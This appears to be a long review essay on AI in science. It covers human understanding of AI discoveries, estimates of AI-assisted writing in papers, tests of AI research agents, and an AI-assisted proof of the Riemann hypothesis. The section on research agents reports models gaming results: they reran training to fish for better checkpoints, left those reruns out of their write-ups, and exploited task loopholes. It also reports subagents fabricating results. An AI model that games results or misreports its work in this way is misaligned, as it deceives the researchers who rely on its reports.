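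The case for human understanding is stronger when a discovery could endanger people. Sahai (2026), in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, a guest essay on Tao's blog, imagines an AI that designs a one-terawatt fusion plant using principles no person has thought of. The AI might prove that the design is safe, but a proof applies only to a mathematical model of the plant. Sahai wants communities of people to understand that model and the evidence for it before anyone builds the plant. He therefore calls for a "deployable intellectual reserve" of mathematically trained people who can study important AI discoveries. AI tools might let fewer people do this, but Sahai replies that deep understanding takes time however good the tools are. His argument justifies studying the discoveries that matter most, which may be a small share of what AI produces.

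Loh (2026), in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, puts more weight on control. He knows of no intelligent species that is vastly more capable than another and still lets the weaker one decide its future, so he wants people to keep enough expertise to stay in charge. They would have to understand what AI was doing, because approving work they couldn't understand would not give them real control.

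### Whether people could keep up

The computer scientist Boaz Barak also wants people to keep control of their future, but he expects them to understand more of AI's work and expects AI to master more of their skills. In *Math after AI*, he warns that anyone who hopes AI will never pose problems, write good explanations or build theories will be disappointed. Tao, by contrast, doesn't believe journals can do without human referees, and he thinks turning results into textbook theory is the stage least suited to AI.

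Barak expects people to keep up with AI because they have always invented abstractions to handle complexity. Abstractions let undergraduates learn quantum mechanics with brains much like those of cave dwellers. AI could use them to compress its findings, and people might skip some steps of a proof, just as they don't check a computer's multiplication.

The undergraduates show that people can learn a theory once it has been compressed, but scientists took decades to compress quantum mechanics. If AI learns to compress theories quickly and well, it could clear much of Tao's backlog. But in November 2026 Tao said that AI still couldn't write a good textbook.

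Barak also believes that curiosity-driven science is good in itself, and that number theory would have been beautiful even without cryptography. On this view, science could still be worth doing even if people did it only as a hobby and contributed nothing useful, as Bostrom predicted. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), Matt Baker says he expects AI will soon be at least as creative as the best mathematicians, and asks what the point of human research would then be.

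Chess is thriving, as Barak notes, although computers have long outplayed people. But a chess player can always start a new game, whereas only one person can be the first to prove a theorem. The Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin cried after OpenAI released a batch of results in October and said, "They have annihilated my field of research," according to *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026). Others care more about the answers, such as a speaker quoted in Physics World (2026) who would let mathematicians "become priests to oracles" if that produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI produced such a proof in November.

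### Competition

Understanding takes time, so a company or country that stops waiting for it may get results sooner. If customers and funders reward speed, everyone else will have to follow or fall behind. The objection is that competition would keep people from insisting on understanding, even if it is valuable.

Cohn argues that people can't separate usefulness from understanding, because someone who doesn't understand a subject tends to ask the wrong question and get an answer that doesn't help. The "technical debt" in his title is a programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. His argument is convincing as long as people ask the questions. It is weaker where a machine can score the results, as in AI research, where Patel expects companies to profit from improvements that nobody fully understands. Even if those shortcuts cause problems in ten years, a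 company that takes them could still beat its competitors in two.

Another answer is to change what science rewards. Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, says nothing prevents mathematicians from giving status, pay and promotions to people who fill gaps in understanding after AI has proved the theorems. Universities could do this more easily than companies because, as Barak explains, they largely let each field judge its own members' work, and tenure gives researchers further protection. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, add that donors gave some endowments specifically for academic mathematics, which universities generally can't spend on anything else.

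A company has no such protection, so governments might have to require that people understand a dangerous project before it is allowed. That could work for Sahai's fusion plant, which would be hard to build in secret. But a country without the rule could get cheap electricity years earlier, or it could have an accident that a slower review would have prevented. People therefore seem more likely to keep understanding the work in universities and regulated industries than in companies racing to release a product.

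### How young researchers would learn

Fourie raises the possibility that junior scientists learn judgement by carrying out research, in which case automating that work could save money now but leave too few good leaders later. His model leaves this out. Cohn explains that students can't understand what AI has found deeply just by reading it. They have to question it and reconstruct it for themselves, which is why mathematics students solve problems and doctoral students write dissertations. Tao learned how the mathematician Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through his difficult papers. He worries that AI will write proofs so smoothly that students can't tell where the hard parts are.

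There is little direct evidence on how AI affects training. Fourie cites a field study in which generative AI raised the productivity of less experienced workers most, but the study measured their output with the tool, which may differ from what they learned. Scientists in Hao's study who used AI became project leaders sooner. They may have learned faster or had less practice before taking charge.

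AI may also discourage people from becoming researchers. Lozano-Robledo (2026), in *What should we tell our students?*, fears that mathematics is about to lose a generation. He reports that many students who planned a year ago to go to graduate school are changing their minds, and he publishes a letter from an undergraduate who asks whether AI will surpass people at pure mathematics within 5 to 10 years. He gives no figures, and students who write to a professor about their worries may not be typical. He advises students to carry on studying mathematics.

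Gans suggests that students could work on problems AI has already solved and pretend the solutions don't exist, though he admits they would have less incentive. Undergraduates already do this with problem sets. A doctorate, however, normally requires a new result, and Avigad says AI can now easily generate results that would have made respectable papers a year ago. Etingof and Gerovitch would therefore rely less on papers and judge young mathematicians more by talks, oral examinations, mentoring and collaborative work. That would test understanding more directly but take more of senior researchers' time.

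Tao wants tight limits on AI in students' training, and Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, advises graduate students to stay connected to proven ways of learning. At Harvard, Tao told students to separate the skills they want to keep from those they are willing to lose. He leaves most of his coding and literature searches to AI but does the mathematics himself. The choice is harder for students, because they don't yet know which skills their judgement will depend on.

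If scientific training fails, the effects could take years to show. If scientists lead laboratories from age 35 to 65 and are spread evenly across those ages, half of those leading in 2041 are now between 20 and 35. If they never learn good judgement, science will have to get it from older leaders or from AI. AI might supply enough of it to keep discoveries coming, but Sahai's reserve would then be short of people who could tell whether the fusion plant was safe.

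## How much of the literature AI writes today

By December 2025, 89% of papers in a large biomedical archive showed signs of AI-assisted writing, but a detector found AI-written passages in only 12.4% of the papers that 13 biomedical journals published that year. Both figures could be roughly right, because the first counts papers in which a language model changed any of the wording, while the second counts papers with at least one passage that a model appears to have written. Neither figure measures how much of the research AI did.

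### Counting marker words

Language models overuse certain words, such as "delves", "pivotal" and "these". People use them too, so one such word doesn't prove that a particular paper had AI help, but a sudden rise across a million papers does show that scientific writing has changed. *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimates from this rise how many papers had AI help. It covers 1.19 million PubMed Central papers from 2017 to 2025 and tracks 379 marker words.

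For each word, they fitted a straight line to the share of papers containing it from 2018 to 2022, and extended the line to 2025. This gave *p*, the share that would contain the word if nobody used a language model. They compared it with *q*, the share that actually contained it. If *a* is the share of papers with AI help, and *r* is the share of those papers that contain the word, then

*q* = (1 − *a*)*p* + *ar*, so *a* = (*q* − *p*)/(*r* − *p*).

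Nobody can observe *r*, but it can't be more than 1. Setting it to 1 gives the smallest value of *a* that fits the data:

*a* ≥ (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*).

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these" (*q* = 0.50), and 33% would have contained it without AI (*p* = 0.33). Out of every 100 abstracts, the 17 extra ones came from the 67 that would have lacked the word. Models therefore added "these" to about 25% of those 67 (0.17/0.67), so they must have helped with at least 25% of all abstracts.

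Counting a single word misses every paper in which the model didn't add it, so Holzwarth and colleagues counted papers that contained at least one word from a set. As the set grows, *r* gets closer to 1 and the minimum gets closer to the true share. But if the set is too large, almost every human-written paper contains one of its words, and a tiny error in *p* can change the estimate greatly. They tried sets of different sizes, discarded those with a standard error above 2.5 percentage points, and kept the one that gave the highest estimate. For abstracts in December 2025, the 200 rarest words gave 11%, while the best set gave 68%. For full papers, the best set gave 89%.

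Holzwarth and colleagues' estimates are so high because they measure the rise in papers containing certain words against the share that had contained none. They used one set of 251 words to compare countries. In 2022, 83% of full papers contained at least one of these words, and in 2025, 95% did. The share therefore rose by 12 points out of a possible 17, or about 70%. After allowing for the earlier trend, their estimate for 2025 was 68% with this set and 77% with the best one.

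The weakest part of the method is *p*. If scientists had picked up the words from reading AI-written text, so that 90% of unassisted papers now contained one, the same 95% would mean AI had helped with only half of papers. Holzwarth and colleagues think people's own vocabulary changes more slowly than that, and some authors now avoid the best-known marker words, which would make the estimate too low. In a simulation, their method came within two points of the right answer, but they had given it the correct *p*, so it didn't test the extrapolation.

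### Differences by section and country

Authors used AI most in the Discussion, where they interpret their results, and least in the Methods. AI use is easier to detect in longer sections, so Holzwarth and colleagues also analysed random passages of 255 words.

| Part of the paper, December 2025 | AI help anywhere in it | AI help in a random 255-word passage |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
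| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper, without the abstract | 89% | 40% |

The last row shows that nearly nine in ten papers had some AI help, but a random passage had it only 40% of the time. According to a Chinese newspaper report, *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (王, 2026), Dmitry Kobak, one of the researchers, is particularly worried about the Results sections because language models can make up data.

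For 2025 as a whole, the estimates were highest for South Korea (85%), China (82%) and Taiwan (80%). They were 39% for the United States and 28% for the United Kingdom. The estimate was 37% across countries where most people speak English natively and 72% across the rest of the world.

These differences may bias the overall estimate. The formula is correct only if authors who use AI would otherwise have used the marker words as often as everyone else. In 2022, 79% of papers from countries without a majority of native English speakers contained one of the 251 words, compared with 92% from English-speaking countries. AI could therefore add marker words to a larger share of the first group's papers that would otherwise have had none, so fewer assisted papers could produce the same overall rise. Averaging the two groups' estimates, weighted by number of papers, gives about 61%, rather than the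 68% for all papers. That average is rough because the paper counts cover 2017 to 2025 and some papers list no country.

### Astronomy and a fading signal

In *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, Saad and Ting (2026) estimated that AI had helped with 20% of astronomy papers in 2024, 54% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026. They counted how often words typical of AI writing appeared in each of 207,111 papers, adjusting for length. Papers from before 2020 showed how often astronomers used these words unaided, and 392 papers whose authors disclosed AI use showed how often they appeared in assisted text.

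The 2025 estimate has a statistical margin of eight percentage points either way, but it depends more on how common the words would have been without AI. The estimate is 54% if their slow rise before 2020 would have continued and about 80% if it would have stopped. The lowest estimate from any version of the analysis was 36%.

Marker words are also becoming a weaker sign of AI use. In 2023, AI-assisted text used them 3.5 times as often as unassisted text, but by 2026 only 1.5 times as often. "Delve" declined after mid-2024, once people knew it as a sign of AI. The 87% figure therefore depends heavily on the few authors who disclose their AI use, who may write differently from those who use AI without disclosing it.

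Saad and Ting also tried the biomedical method on their full texts with neutral words such as "galaxy" and "redshift", which models shouldn't use more often than people do. The result should have been close to zero, but it was 51%, higher than the 47% they got with marker words. The typical paper had grown from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word.

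This is a good reason to doubt the exact figure of 89%. But longer papers can't explain the results for fixed-length passages, and about two-thirds of the biomedical passages from abstracts and Discussions showed AI help. So AI probably helped with most of those papers, even if 89% is too high.

Kyle Siler of the University of Toronto estimated that 57% of articles from four large publishers showed AI influence in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. He compared the number of AI marker words per 1,000 words in articles from before and after 2022. Holzwarth and colleagues consider his figure too low, because many AI-assisted articles use marker words no more often than some human-written ones.

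Older estimates were much lower. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, estimated that 12% of papers in 2024 contained such text, with the strongest growth in engineering and the weakest in fields such as philosophy, history and law. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, found up to 22% in computer science by September 2024. Newer estimates are higher partly because AI use has grown and partly because the methods have changed. Kobak's team previously estimated that AI helped with at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024, but its new method gives 31% for the same year. According to 王, Kobak at first suspected a mistake in the new calculation.

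### Detecting whole passages

A detector classifies each text separately. Pangram, a commercial detector that several research teams have used, is a neural network trained to distinguish human writing from machine writing. By default, it divides a document into windows of 250 to 350 words and flags any window it calculates is more than 75% likely to be AI-generated.

*Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* used the AI-text detector Pangram on papers from 13 biomedical journals, leaving out their methods sections. Pangram flagged none of 1,000 papers from 2021, but flagged at least one passage in 12.4% of those from 2025. The share was 32% for South Korean institutions, 26% for Chinese ones and 7.4% for American ones, the same order as in the marker-word results.

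Pangram also caught nearly all the sections that She had several chatbots write from scratch, but lighter help is harder to detect. In a small test, the chairs of the position-paper track at NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine learning conference, found that Pangram never flagged text that AI had only proofread or lightly copy-edited, and that it missed every passage in which AI had written 20% or less. Holzwarth could therefore count a paper that a model had polished from start to finish as AI-assisted, while She could count the same paper as human-written. This probably explains most of the gap between 77% and 12.4% for biomedical papers in 2025.

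The results also depend on window size. Pangram flagged every window in 28.2% of the position papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026, but only 2.2% when the windows were about 100 words long. With smaller windows, a few AI-written sentences are less likely to get a long human passage flagged, but Pangram also misses more AI text. It missed at least one small window in each of ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT, so these scores can't show whether the true share of fully AI-written papers was closer to 2% or 28%.

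Detectors can also give different results for a paper's abstract and its full text. Elazar and Antoniak found that Pangram flagged 23.3% of the abstracts of ordinary computer science papers on arXiv in 2025, and 43.3% of those of review papers. When they ran Pangram on the full texts of the papers with flagged abstracts, it flagged only 57.9% of them. This check could only lower the estimate, because they didn't test the full texts of papers whose abstracts Pangram hadn't flagged. unslop (2026), which makes its own detector, reports a paper that scored under 20% on its abstract and over 70% on its body.

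unslop's detector flagged about a third of new arXiv papers. By its own figures, it catches 85% of AI-written academic text and wrongly flags 0.4% of human papers. If *t* is the true share, then 0.85*t* + 0.004(1 − *t*) = 0.33, which makes *t* about 39%. Missed cases matter much more than false alarms here, but a company's tests of its own product deserve some caution.

| Source | Papers | What it counts | Share |
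|---|---|---|---|
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical, December 2025 | Any AI help with the wording | 89% |
| Saad and Ting | Astronomy, first half of 2026 | Any AI help with the wording | 87% |
| Siler | Four publishers, 2025 | Unusually frequent marker words | 57% |
| NeurIPS | Datasets and evaluations track, 2026 | At least half of the windows flagged | 43.7% |
| unslop | arXiv, to mid-2026 | Full text reads as machine-written | About 33% |
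| Elazar and Antoniak | Ordinary computer science papers, 2025 | Abstract flagged | 23.3% |
| She | 13 biomedical journals, 2025 | At least one passage flagged | 12.4% |

Timing explains some of the spread. The NeurIPS figure rose from 5.6% to 43.7% in a year. Published papers also lag behind submissions, because authors may have written them a year or more before they appeared. She's result therefore partly reflects how biologists wrote in 2024.

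### What authors disclose

Very few authors report their use of AI, so researchers have to estimate it from vocabulary. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or 0.1%, disclosed AI help with writing. The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025, when about 40 papers showed signs of AI for each one that disclosed it. About 70% of the 5,114 journals they examined had a policy on AI, but AI-written text grew about as fast in those journals as in the others. Some of the policies may have been too new to make a difference.

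In astronomy, 0.81% of papers disclosed AI use in 2025, about one disclosure for every 66 papers that showed traces of AI. Many authors who didn't disclose it broke no rule because, as Gray points out, publishers often don't require disclosure for copy-editing. Others may fear that editors will doubt their originality.

Authors also seem more willing to admit to editing with AI than to generating text with it. Gray reports that about 80% of disclosures mention proofreading or editing and only 3.5% mention generating text, a ratio of roughly 23 to 1. In a survey by the publisher Springer Nature, 28% of researchers had used AI for editing and 8% for writing a first draft, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. In *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, telescoper (2026) writes from experience as a journal editor that even authors who declare AI use understate how much they used it.

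### Papers that AI researched

There is no reliable count of papers in which AI did most of the research, or of autonomous papers, in which it also chose the question. The closest figures are for papers whose text is entirely AI-written. One analysis using the AI-text detector Pangram found six among 5,077 papers from a machine learning conference, and none of the six disclosed that AI had written them. Pangram's false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.1%, which would produce about five mistakes in that sample. But 16 of 18 other papers by the same senior authors also contained AI text, so mistakes probably don't explain the six. *Nature*'s article "Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI" reported that Pangram classified 1% of 19,490 submissions to another machine learning conference, ICLR 2026, as fully AI-generated and 9% as more than half AI text.

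Even a perfect detector of AI-written text couldn't count the studies that AI carried out. It would flag human studies that a model had only written up, and it would miss cases like the eigenweights paper, where AI did the research but humans wrote the text.

Another approach is to count the papers that automated systems have produced. The bulk system FARS wrote 266 short papers in its two reported runs, and Fujimura's agent wrote five. Together, these are less than 1% of the submissions arXiv received in October 2026 alone. This count is a minimum, because people can run such systems without telling anyone and submit the papers under their own names. A Stanford conference that He and Bu mention requires AI first authors, so it can't show how common such papers are elsewhere.

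Records of how scientists use AI suggest that people still direct most of the work. In OpenAI's data on academic users of ChatGPT, Liao and colleagues found that scientists developing a research question usually supplied the idea and asked AI to refine or evaluate it. After about a third of their requests for help with carrying out research, they asked for clarification, checks or revisions. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), which studied Google's Gemini and surveyed over 600 scientists, found that scientists also used language models for analysis and coding, not just for editing prose. AI therefore does some of the research behind many papers, but nobody has measured how often it does most of the research.

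A proper count would need records of how the work was done. For 123 suspicious submissions, the NeurIPS chairs asked for version histories showing that people had developed the substance before AI edited the text. Similar records of the analysis and experiments, from a random sample of papers, could show whether people or AI did the research.

AI now helps with the wording of most papers, at least in biomedicine and astronomy, so in the loosest sense the prediction that AI will write most papers has already come true in those fields. Even if AI helped word every paper, that would be little evidence of who did the research.

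## Whether AI can carry out a whole research project

The most direct way to test whether AI can do research is to give it a whole project and have experts judge the result. Researchers have mostly done this in machine learning, where every experiment can run on a computer. The results so far are much weaker than in mathematics, where AI has settled questions that people had failed to answer for more than a century.

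### The AI Scientist at a workshop

The AI Scientist, built by the company Sakana AI with several universities, works in four phases. A language model collects research ideas within a subfield that a person has named, and discards any that resemble existing papers too closely. The system then runs experiments, writes a paper in a conference's standard format and reviews it.

The experimental phase uses a tree search, because code often fails and first ideas rarely work. Each point in the tree is one attempt at an experiment, with a plan, a program and its results. If the program crashes, or a model that can read images finds a fault in the graphs, the system labels the attempt buggy. It then extends several attempts at once, repairing some of the buggy ones and trying to improve the most promising of the others. The search starts with a simple prototype, then tunes the settings, runs the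 main experiments and removes parts of the method to see which ones matter. The best attempt at each stage becomes the starting point for the next. Producing a complete paper takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* describes a blind test at a 2025 workshop on negative results in deep learning. The team submitted three AI-written papers to the workshop, which reviewed 43 in total. Reviewers knew that AI had written some of the submissions but not which ones. One paper's scores of 6, 7 and 6 averaged 6.33, above the usual threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The team withdrew the successful paper, as agreed beforehand, but the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

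The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so one acceptance from three AI papers is a modest result. If each paper had a 70% chance, at least one would get in 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³), and two acceptances would be typical. Even if each had only a 30% chance, at least one would get in 66% of the time.

People had also chosen the most promising outputs at every stage, checking that the idea suited the workshop, the code worked and the formatting was correct. They did not change the papers. The team's researchers thought that one of the three papers was good enough for the workshop and none was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

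This test is now old. The published methods list OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all released by May 2025. Some of these came out after the workshop had chosen its papers, so the tested version must have relied partly on even older models. On Epoch AI's index of model capability, GPT-5, which is newer than all four, scores 150, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.

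Better models seem to write better papers. The team built an automated reviewer, which gave higher scores to papers from newer models and placed those from the latest models close to workshop standard. But this reviewer is lenient. It accepted 52% of the 2025 conference papers that human reviewers had rejected. In an earlier experiment where two human committees judged the same papers, one committee accepted 17% of the papers the other had rejected.

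Later systems have gone further. The company Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted in 2025 for the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language technology, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer reviewers. *AI for Auto-Research* describes ARIS, a system that ran more than 20 experiments overnight, removed claims that the results didn't support and raised a draft's review score from 5.0 to 7.5.

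But an acceptance is weak evidence that a system is reliable, because a developer can cheaply produce and submit many papers and announce only the successes. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) add that peer review involves a lot of chance. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second review would reject about half of the accepted ones.

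### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether a model can invent something as useful as a recent human invention, so it does not depend on peer review (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had never seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

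Each model got 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and a strong existing method to beat, but had no internet access. It had to generate ideas, program them, analyse the experiments and decide when to stop.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. The figure dropped to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that fell within the task. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Epoch AI's full report puts Fable 5's figure at 2%, which is practically no improvement.

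Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs, which let random variation produce a higher score. If results follow a bell curve, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 described its reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Anyone using such a system for research would have to check every result, which would cancel part of the saving.

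Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging its source. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, so both had trouble carrying out a good idea even when they didn't need to invent it.

SDPO is a demanding standard because it is a human idea that worked, and many people who try to invent a training method presumably fail and never publish. The test also compares AI with people on only one invention. The result is good evidence that these models couldn't match a successful research team on this problem, but weaker evidence that they were worse than an ordinary team.

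Models do better when one number defines success. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, the task was to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one chip. Fable 5 beat the previous record, though partly by exploiting loopholes in the task. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that an AI method improved a piece of code used in AlphaFold by more than 15% over the best human versions. Experts who designed the task called the method's strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

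The same post contrasts such results with Muon, a training method that came from original human research and cut the time to train a small language model by 21%. The percentages are similar, but other researchers can use a new training method on many models, while faster code for one calculation helps only where that calculation occurs.

Research includes deciding how to measure success. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that in November, five models fell below the target on FrontierML, a set of 25 machine learning challenges in which agents had 12 hours to develop their own experiments and measures.

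### Two questions with unpublished answers

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could make progress on questions that no single score can settle. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked original authors to grade the results. They call this a shadow evaluation. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data.

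Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, a separate budget for experiments and full internet access. The graders had spent months on the same question, whereas a blind reviewer has only a few hours.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

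The graders nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with hypotheses much like the human authors' early ideas, but both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small and inconclusive experiments. The agent studying personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals and, when these failed, concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

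AI reviewers had identified many of the same problems. Each agent could send its finished paper to a separate AI reviewer, which saw nothing else and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed to run different experiments. If AI can judge research better than it can do it, developers might use those judgements to train better researchers. But both papers were poor, so the test can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

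Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to strengthen their conclusions. In five cases, a subagent (a helper working for the main agent) made up or misreported results, and the main agent caught the problem each time. This is a better record than in Epoch AI's test, possibly because Epoch AI's models had a score to raise, while these agents could report a negative result. The models and instructions also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

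The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. But both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which was enough to get them rejected without review. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. Two questions are too few to estimate a general success rate. The experiment also tested only ambitious research, so agents might do better on modest follow-up studies.

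The pattern fits what METR saw at Anthropic, where AI mostly helped people do research. A laboratory can gain a lot from an agent that does the engineering if people choose the experiments and notice when an approach has failed. But both tests used models from around mid-2026, and Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than those of a year earlier.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

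In mathematics, AI has produced results that would make any human career. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For a number *s* greater than 1, this function is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function to complex numbers *s*, which have a real and an imaginary part. The Riemann hypothesis is that, apart from a family of simple known exceptions, the function equals zero only where the real part of *s* is 1/2.

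These zeros control how regularly prime numbers occur. A smooth formula gives an estimate of about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion. If the hypothesis is true, that estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

Levent Alpöge released his proof on 20 November 2026. By his account, he found two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then came up with many of the decisive steps. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

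One of those steps adapted an older argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had worked on a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. His argument depends on how many times a polynomial vanishes at the same point, which can be found by differentiating it. Nobody can differentiate a whole number in the same way, so the new proof uses a chain of transformations called theta lifts instead. To study primes up to a size *X*, Claude suggested a chain of length √*X*, which Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians.

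AI carried out this research, but humans contributed substantially. Riemann posed the question, and an expert who had been preparing for the problem since he was a student supplied the general approach. Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis in August, although that attempt produced a new result about the zeta function. The later attempt may have succeeded because of Alpöge's guidance or because the models had improved.

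### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

The Riemann proof came at the end of half a year of major AI results in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, dates the start of this period to May, when OpenAI announced that a model had resolved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points, among a given number in a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. In July, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) cited this result as proof that AI could make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released 706 significant results at once.

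In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record was four in a year, so the recent rate was about 16 times as high.

Only a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade, so AI has not mainly been disproving conjectures by finding a single exception. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, rejects the suggestion that AI has solved only those famous problems that happened to suit it, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the result to watch for. Few of them expected it this soon. Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted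 proof might come in 2050, and a panel of skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026.

These results still build on people's earlier work. Scientific American reports that the Navier–Stokes proof used an approach developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working on the problem with Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted the same method. Patel's figure of 88 hours for the solution therefore leaves out years of human preparation, though human mathematicians rely on their predecessors too.

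### Why proof checkers make a difference

Mathematicians can trust a proof that nobody has read if a computer has checked every step. The Riemann proof is about 17 million lines long in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. Lean's kernel, a small central program, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps. It rejects wrong proofs, however many a model tries first and however persuasive they sound.

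Machine learning reviewers are much less reliable at separating good papers from bad than a proof checker is at separating valid proofs from invalid ones. In the NeurIPS experiment, one committee accepted 48% of the papers that the other had accepted and 17% of those it had rejected. Suppose an AI system writes 100 papers and only one is good. If reviewers accepted good and bad papers at those rates, they would accept on average about 0.5 good papers and 17 bad ones, so fewer than 3% of the accepted papers would be good. If the system instead wrote 100 proofs and only one was valid, a correct proof checker would accept only the valid one, so mathematicians can use a system that usually fails.

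In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes checking the proof on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files passed, and the results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, written by different programmers, found no errors in the almost 1.5 million definitions and results that the main theorems rely on, so a mistake would now have to go undetected by several separate programs.

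People still need to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, because Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes the statement. Rubinstein therefore printed the five main theorems exactly as they appear in Lean and explained why they amount to the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation. People can check five statements even when a proof is millions of lines long.

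Writing proofs in Lean used to be too slow to do routinely. In August, Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about eleven days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. When proofs can be translated into Lean that quickly, mathematicians can formally verify new results instead of waiting years for experts to read them.

Verification doesn't provide the understanding that Tao wants from mathematics. Mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true well before they could explain why. Rubinstein is writing a human-readable account of the proof with the help of several AI models, and by 22 November his draft had reached 265 pages. It still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove, so readers had to rely on the Lean version for much of the argument.

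### Answering questions and asking them

This record is consistent with Toby Ord's distinction between proving theorems and asking powerful questions. People posed the Riemann hypothesis, the Navier–Stokes problem and the unit distance problem. But djbinder's list is bound to favour human questions, because a problem has to be around for a while before many papers mention it.

People also made many of these questions precise enough to answer. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, had to work out the most sensible version of the problems Erdős had stated ambiguously. Bloom hoped that clearing away the obscure problems would leave a core of difficult ones that mark the limits of current knowledge. AI could do much of this clearing while people decided which problems belonged in the core.

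Patel accepts most of Ord's point about what AI can do now but disputes how much it matters, arguing that AI can achieve a great deal without asking powerful questions. This argument is strong where people have already stated valuable problems clearly, as they had in mathematics, but weaker where choosing the problem is most of the work. In both shadow evaluations, the agents had the question from the start and still failed, because they couldn't work out which smaller questions to ask next.

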